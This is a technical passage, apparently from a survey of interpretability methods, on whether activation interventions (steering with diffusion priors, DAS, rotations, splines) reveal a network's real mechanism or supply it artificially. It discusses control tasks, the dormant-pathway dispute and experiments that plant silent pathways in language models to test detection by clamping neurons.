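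Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, train a flow from noise to natural activations, as Luo and colleagues do, but also give it a description of the text, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, they run the flow partway back toward noise under a source description, then forward again under the target description. They add no random noise, so if the two descriptions are the same, an accurate solver returns the original activation. In their tests on personas, which counted only sufficiently coherent answers, the method produced the strongest target traits on all three models. Because the training data link activations to descriptions of the desired behavior, the flow can supply typical features of that behavior in a way that an unconditional prior cannot.

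### Corrections without an edit

A prior trained on unlabeled activations can still change the variable under test. The most direct check is to apply the correction to unedited activations. Hinjos and Urcelay did this in their protein experiments and found a large effect.

Their procedure hides 10 percent of a protein's amino acids, edits the activations at those positions and uses ESM-2 to fill them in. Over 30 repetitions, about 96 percent of positions are refilled at least once. To steer hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water, they added a difference of means to the activations while keeping each activation's length fixed. The table shows the change in hydrophobicity when the steering strength is zero.

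| Starting proteins | Resampling only | Resampling with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low hydrophobicity | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| High hydrophobicity | −0.28 | +0.54 |

Resampling alone moves both groups toward the middle, as expected. The correction raises both by about 0.8, which is 1.77 times the standard deviation among natural proteins. If the researchers had only steered upward and compared results with and without the correction, they would have mistaken this shift for more effective steering.

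They attribute the shift to the mix of amino acids that is typical under the prior. The shift may also have occurred because they trained the prior on complete sequences but applied it at hidden positions. The correction may turn the activation for a hidden amino acid into one for a common amino acid, such as leucine, whose share rose by about six percentage points.

Hinjos and Urcelay removed the shift by steering both upward and downward and taking the difference between the results. Even without the shift, the correction made steering much more effective.

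| Steering strength | Difference, uncorrected | Difference, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.128 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.257 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 0.642 | 1.40 | 3.38 |

The result depends on the direction of steering, so the prior does not simply replace the edit with a fixed output. But the prior may amplify the edit. If denoising settles on one particular amino acid, a small edit could determine which one. The large effect at low strengths would then come partly from the prior, and would be a poor measure of how strongly ESM-2 itself responds to the edit.

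The same control weakens their result for helices, a common protein structure. They steered toward helices by setting an autoencoder feature to a high value, and describe this as the clearest success among four structures. The correction alone raised the share of amino acids in helices from 54 to 77 percent. Setting the feature as well never raised the share above 80 percent, so most of the gain over the unedited, uncorrected sequences came from the correction.

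Measures of typicality need a similar check. Strong steering raised the prior's diffusion loss from 0.869 to 1.743, and one correction brought it back to 0.944. The correction therefore works as designed, but the same prior made the correction and computed the score. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the activations were no more typical with correction than without, and the proteins were not predicted to fold any better. The researchers blame the repeated resampling, which lowered the folding score substantially even without steering.

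The lowest steering strengths Luo and colleagues tested were 0.2 for personas and autoencoder features and 1 for sentiment. Without a test at zero, it is unclear how much their correction alone changes the sentiment or persona of the text. Their comparison at equal fluency rules out the possibility that the correction only weakens the edit, but not that it adds content of its own. GLP represents concepts clearly enough to be capable of adding content. Its best single neurons predicted 113 concepts, such as whether an athlete plays baseball, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best neurons in Llama itself. GLP might therefore complete a partial edit with features that usually accompany it.

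To help separate the prior's effect from the steering vector's, one could add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, apply the correction, and measure the same concept. If the text also became more positive, the prior would be responsible for at least part of the effect. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Hinjos and Urcelay appear to have published this comparison.

The controls matter even more for interchange interventions, which neither group tested. In the product code, swapping along the direction (1, 1) fails for half of the pairs, which end up at points such as (0, 0) or (2, 0). Suppose a perfect prior then corrects every result with a small amount of noise, leaving the successful swaps where they are. The point (0, 0) moves to one of the four natural states at random, and (2, 0) moves to (1, 1) or (1, −1) with equal probability. Half of the failed swaps now succeed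 by chance, so the IIA rises from 50 to 75 percent, and every activation is natural. But the swap doesn't isolate the variable any better, because the noise determined the truth value in those cases. Repeating each swap with different noise would reveal this, since the answer would vary for the same base and source.

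## How to tell whether an intervention found the behavior or supplied it

An intervention can produce the expected output in a network that never computes it that way, as the perfect scores on untrained language models showed. Researchers can check for such artificial successes by repeating the experiment with arbitrary labels, untrained networks or new data, but an intervention can pass these tests and still work through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. On one task, the artificial successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were, so keeping an edit near the activation manifold does not show that the network is using its normal mechanism.

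### Training signals and missing controls

The table compares the nine methods by what researchers trained or fitted, on what signal, and which comparisons they made.

| Method | Trained or fitted part | Training signal | Freedom | Compared with | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient edits in Othello-GPT | a two-layer probe for each square | board states | a different direction for every activation | no edit; probes on an untrained network; later, fixed vectors | edited activations against natural ones |
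| Onion intervention | token vectors and their scales | the correct edited list | 34 numbers per channel | linear swaps; fixed scales; networks without feedback | edited states against natural ones |
| Steering by rotation | directions, and in one method an angle predictor | labeled examples | an angle within a plane | adding fixed vectors | length copied from another input |
| Kernel erasure | a projection and a map back to activations | concept labels | one direction among kernel features, plus a small network | linear erasure; predictors with other kernels | the network's behavior after the edit |
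| Invertible networks | a RevNet | counterfactual outputs | any function a RevNet of that size can fit | simpler maps; untrained networks; other algorithms; new names | activity in later layers |
| HyperDAS | a hypernetwork and a shared subspace | correct answers after each swap | tokens and subspace chosen for each pair of prompts | a version of DAS at fixed positions | new entities; an untrained model |
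| Curves for weekdays and ages | a spline through average activations | correct answers, used for grouping | one coordinate along the curve | a straight line that replaces the whole activation | a straight line in the same 64 dimensions; omitted values |
| Learned distance | an encoder | distances between outputs | a path through all 4,096 dimensions | a straight line and a spline in 64 dimensions | a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions; omitted answers |
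| Diffusion prior | a denoising network | unlabeled activations | up to 3.3 billion parameters | the same edit without correction | a random edit with correction |

The training signal matters more than the number of parameters. The onion intervention, the RevNet and HyperDAS are all trained on the same kind of output that later counts as success, whereas the diffusion prior, by far the largest model in the table, is never trained on the desired answers. The onion formula limits what the intervention can learn from this signal. The RevNet and HyperDAS have much more freedom, so they need stronger controls, but only the RevNet experiments included untrained networks as a control.

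### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the same problem for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe that labels parts of speech accurately may read them from the activations, or it may recognize each word and remember its usual label. To measure how well a probe can memorize, they built a *control task* that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech. "Dog" might be labeled a past-tense verb every time it occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

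The table gives their results, in percent, for ELMo, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

For the linear probe, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. The large hidden layer improves accuracy by only 0.1 points on real labels but by 21.6 on random labels, so its small gain may well come from memorization. A much smaller hidden layer is more selective and about as accurate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. It was then the most popular way to limit probes.

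Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from individual words being easier to recognize there.

If a probe has low selectivity, the activations may still contain the property, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on something else. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe, and not the activations, can be responsible for high accuracy on a control task, which uses random labels. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe was 74.48 percent accurate on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones,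 although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

A control task should also target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by judging a state from its position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

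### Asking an intervention for arbitrary words

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They swapped a single direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how far this moved the model from the base's answer b to the source's answer s:

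effect = log [ (p(b)/p(s) before the swap) × (p(s)/p(b) after the swap) ]

The control task replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" but keeps the same two groups of sentences. No model should choose between "dog" and "give" based on the gender of a name, so an intervention that makes it do so has supplied the behavior.

Suppose a swap changes "he" from four times as probable as "she" to a quarter as probable. The effect is log(4 × 4) = 2.77. In the control task, "dog" and "give" start out equally probable, and a newly trained swap makes "give" eight times as probable as "dog", an effect of log 8 = 2.08. The selectivity is 2.77 − 2.08 = 0.69, so an equally flexible intervention can produce most of the original effect without any natural mechanism.

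The table gives averages over all tasks for DAS and for swaps along the direction of a linear probe.

| Model size | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe but is less selective. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its swaps sometimes move the control words slightly the wrong way. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its training on the model's outputs, which the probe never receives.

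However, the control task measures what DAS can do when no natural mechanism is available. On the real task, DAS may still find the direction the network uses, if that direction is easier to find than an artificial one. In two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined closely, DAS and the probes largely agreed on which tokens and layers mattered most, which suggests that DAS was not finding effects at random.

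They tested only one-dimensional linear swaps and left nonlinear methods to future work. The same control would be easy to apply to HyperDAS, for example by training it to make Llama answer "dog" whenever the source city is in France.

### What other controls rule out

An untrained network has no learned mechanism to find, so if an intervention works equally well on one, its success on the trained network is not evidence of such a mechanism. RevNets failed this test, and *CausalGym* found that DAS also had some effect on untrained models. An intervention that works only after training depends on something the network has learned, but this could be a general ability, such as retrieving names, rather than the hypothesized variable.

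Testing an intervention on new names or entities can show that it relies on a lookup table, as it did for RevNets applied to untrained language models. This test cannot detect an artificial mechanism that generalizes as well as a real one.

Comparing the nonlinear map with a linear map that swaps the same number of coordinates and is trained on the same data shows how much the extra flexibility contributes. If the linear map does as well, the experiment gives no reason to think the code is nonlinear. A nonlinear intervention can also work on a linear code, as the onion intervention did. If the linear map does worse, the code may be nonlinear, or the nonlinear map may have produced the improvement itself.

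Researchers can also test a kind of map by using it to try to confirm an algorithm they know is wrong. If they succeed, as Sutter and colleagues did with a RevNet, a high IIA with that kind of map cannot identify the network's algorithm. Linear maps can also fail this test, as *Parasite Features* showed with a gender rule for verbs. The paper still recommends more expressive maps for tasks where simple ones fail, if researchers check for artificial connections.

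### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even a swap along one direction can pass several of these tests for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

On natural inputs, h₁ varies but has no effect on the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, and h₃ carries the input's value to the output. Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. Replacing the base's h₃ with the source's changes the output to 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but this is because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs activates h₂.

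To look for this in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues tried to change the model's information about which name comes first in an indirect object identification task. They trained DAS to find one direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. Then they removed the part of each direction that later computations ignore. If that part is only incidental, removing it should make little difference.

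The table gives the average reduction in the difference between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Swap | Feed-forward layer: reduction | Answers changed | Residual stream: reduction | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
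| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and copying the whole activation has no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Every part of the residual stream is used by some later component, so the researchers used the part ignored by three attention heads known to matter for the task. The artificial direction in the feed-forward layer still worked on test sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so testing on new data did not reveal the problem. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones.

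Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the small network's output can also be written as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On natural inputs this is x − x + x. One can therefore describe the network as having either a dormant pathway or two active copies of x that cancel. Swapping along (1, 1, 0) changes only the first copy. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for the small network, but they find it implausible that so many layers of a real model would contain copies that cancel exactly.

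Wu and colleagues also argue that the test wrongly rejects h₃. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of h₃ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the same calculation gives 2.6 for the artificial direction, so it does not favor either description. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one, and both swaps then give 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make h₃ look worse, but it does not. Their broader point still holds, because neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network. The network has only one output, so removing the part it ignores leaves the same direction in both cases. GPT-2's feed-forward layer outputs 768 numbers, so the test can be more informative there.

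Wu and colleagues also question the strength of the evidence. They argue that an intervention that changes 4.2 percent of answers would normally count as a failure, since the model solves over 90 percent of the examples. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so a 46.7 percent reduction from one of them is substantial. Makelov and colleagues also ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can overfit its one pair, and that it is consistent with the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

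The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on name order, found an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward layer, and concluded that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about name order. The comparison with the whole activation supports the same conclusion, and it doesn't require deciding which pathways count as dormant. However, a direction that has a slightly larger effect than the whole activation is not decisive evidence, because the DAS direction in the residual stream also had a somewhat larger effect.

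### Harmless and harmful changes

Whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to show. Grant and colleagues call a change v harmless to a later computation ψ if

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h)

for every relevant activation h. The change then has no effect on the result of ψ, although it may still affect steps inside it. A change is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs and thereby misleads us about the mechanism. The same change can be harmless to the claim that a direction controls the output and harmful to the claim that the network normally uses it.

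An edit may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their toy circuit with a context value that can push the output toward a third class, C. On natural inputs, the circuit never outputs C when this value is below 1. After a difference-of-means edit meant to change the output from B to A, the circuit outputs A when the value is below 0.75, but C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Testing the edit only with context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

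To keep edits closer to natural activations, they add another term to the training loss of DAS. If a swap should produce particular values of the algorithm's variables, they average the natural activations that have those values. Call this average m and the edited activation ĥ. The new term is

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − m‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, m)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The total loss is L_DAS + ε L_CL, with a small weight ε. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

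They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions found by DAS, using artificial data with ten classes. They measured the gap between edited and natural activations by the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The new loss reduced this gap from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 percent with either loss. The new loss also gave better results when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another.

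The average m may be unnatural when the code is nonlinear. In the product code, the two states that mean false average to (0, 0), which means neither true nor false. If the algorithm's only variable is the truth value, the new loss would pull edits toward this point. Grant and colleagues also caution that hidden pathways may remain active even when the distance is reduced, and they leave open how to identify harmful changes.

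### Planting pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions use the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding pathways they could switch off. They tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

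Each planted unit reads an activation x in a layer after the edit and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers do not change. If an intervention pushes u·x above the threshold, the unit switches on and can affect the answer.

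Each configuration contains 24 units. Half of them read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, which an edit can reach by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions with little natural variation. Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly toward an output.
- *Hijack* pathways add input to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
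- *Distributed* pathways spread this input over 64 neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

After every intervention, Liu and Chen ran the model again with the pathways switched off. Suppose the target answer leads by a margin of 4 with the pathways on and 1.5 with them off. The pathways supplied 2.5 of the 4, more than half, so the success is *pathway-dominated*. If the margin instead falls to −1 with the pathways off, the answer changes, and Liu and Chen call the original result a *wrong-mechanism success*.

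### Distance from natural activations

One way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to look for edited activations that are far from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They scored both measures by AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success is farther away than a genuine one, with 0.5 being chance.

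On the gender task, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the scores never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the natural mechanism often takes a larger edit. Two other measures, including one that Grant and colleagues proposed, did better in some cases but fell well below chance in others.

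### DAS prefers the easier pathway

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models with planted pathways. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions along which activations naturally vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This version should mostly fail, because it has little access to the natural mechanism. The ranges in the table cover silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

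| Model | Gender: DAS successes dominated by pathways | Verbs: DAS successes dominated by pathways | Gender: success rate of restricted DAS | Of these, dominated by pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | nearly 100% |

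On the gender task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The success rate, which was about 90 percent in GPT-2, for example, did not reveal this. On verb agreement in the same model, where the natural signal is strong, DAS made little use of the planted pathways. DAS apparently uses whichever mechanism is easier to control.

These percentages do not estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen built the pathways to have strong effects, and training naturally favors such pathways. On the gender task, in-range pathways accounted for far fewer of DAS's successes, between 6 and 25 percent.

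### Clamping neurons to their natural range

The distance at the edited site was a poor guide, so Liu and Chen also tested whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. Their measure, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, has four steps.

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of each later feed-forward neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Make the intervention and note the answer and its margin.
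3. Repeat the run, but limit every later neuron to its normal range for that answer.
4. Divide the loss in margin by the typical margin on natural prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is normally between 0 and 2 when the model answers "she", but an intervention raises it to 7. Clamping lowers it to 2, the top of its normal range. If the margin for "she" then falls from 5 to 1, and a typical natural margin is 4, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. An unusual change that does not affect the answer scores zero. The method doesn't require labeling mechanisms as right or wrong.

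The AUROC among successful interventions was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. It is high partly by design, because these pathways push individual neurons out of their normal range. For silent pathways, clamping switches the planted units off.

In-range pathways are a harder test. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 2 but are never high together. If an intervention sets both to 2, clamping changes neither, because both values are within range. Liu and Chen therefore tried projecting each later activation onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations, and then clamping it. The table gives the AUROC for in-range pathways.

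| Model | Gender, clamping | Gender, projection and clamping | Verbs, clamping | Verbs, projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in the three larger models, but it is no better than chance on the gender task in Qwen. That estimate is uncertain because only six configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. The method also clamps neurons only at the final token and does not intervene on attention, so it could miss pathways elsewhere.

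### Unmodified models and the Qwen exception

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-activation copying, difference-of-means edits and ordinary DAS, this share averaged at most 0.8 percent for every model and task.

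Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. It still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples when the researchers excluded only two directions, the one DAS had already found and the one with the most natural variation. None of these 2,232 successes scored above 1. A successful restricted intervention is not necessarily artificial, because the model may represent the variable in more directions than the researchers excluded.

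In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1 under the same restriction. All came from edits at the final token, and they involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but went beyond their normal range, not usually silent ones. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates for wrong-mechanism successes but can't confirm them, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself and make the answer look more dependent on unusual activity than it was.

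The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only for some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways. The test would therefore almost never detect ordinary interventions that relied on unnatural combinations of neurons, even if they were common.

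### What this implies for manifold-aware methods

Splines and generative priors are meant to keep an edited activation close to natural ones. Liu and Chen tested neither, but their results show why closeness doesn't prove that an intervention found the behavior. A planted unit switches on as soon as an activation goes slightly beyond the range of the benchmark prompts, and a method that follows the manifold only approximately can make an error of that size. Distance from the manifold doesn't prove that the mechanism is wrong either, since many genuine successes were further away than the artificial ones.

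An activation can also be natural by itself but unnatural in its context. This can happen, for example, when a diffusion prior corrects each token's activation separately. Later layers combine information from all the tokens, so they may then enter a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

Applying the restriction to later layers worked better, at least in GPT-2. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for later activations that were far from natural ones with the intended answer. On the gender task with silent, hijack and distributed pathways, DAS's success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, but the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The penalty did not prevent false successes when DAS had little access to the natural mechanism. In that case, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still depended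 mainly on planted pathways.

The same approach could test steering along the weekday curve. Researchers could record the activation ranges of later neurons in ordinary runs that answer "Wednesday", then steer another run to Wednesday and check whether it still gives that answer when those neurons are clamped to the recorded ranges. To test a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, they would first need ordinary prompts that produce a similar mixture of answers, so that they have natural ranges to compare with.
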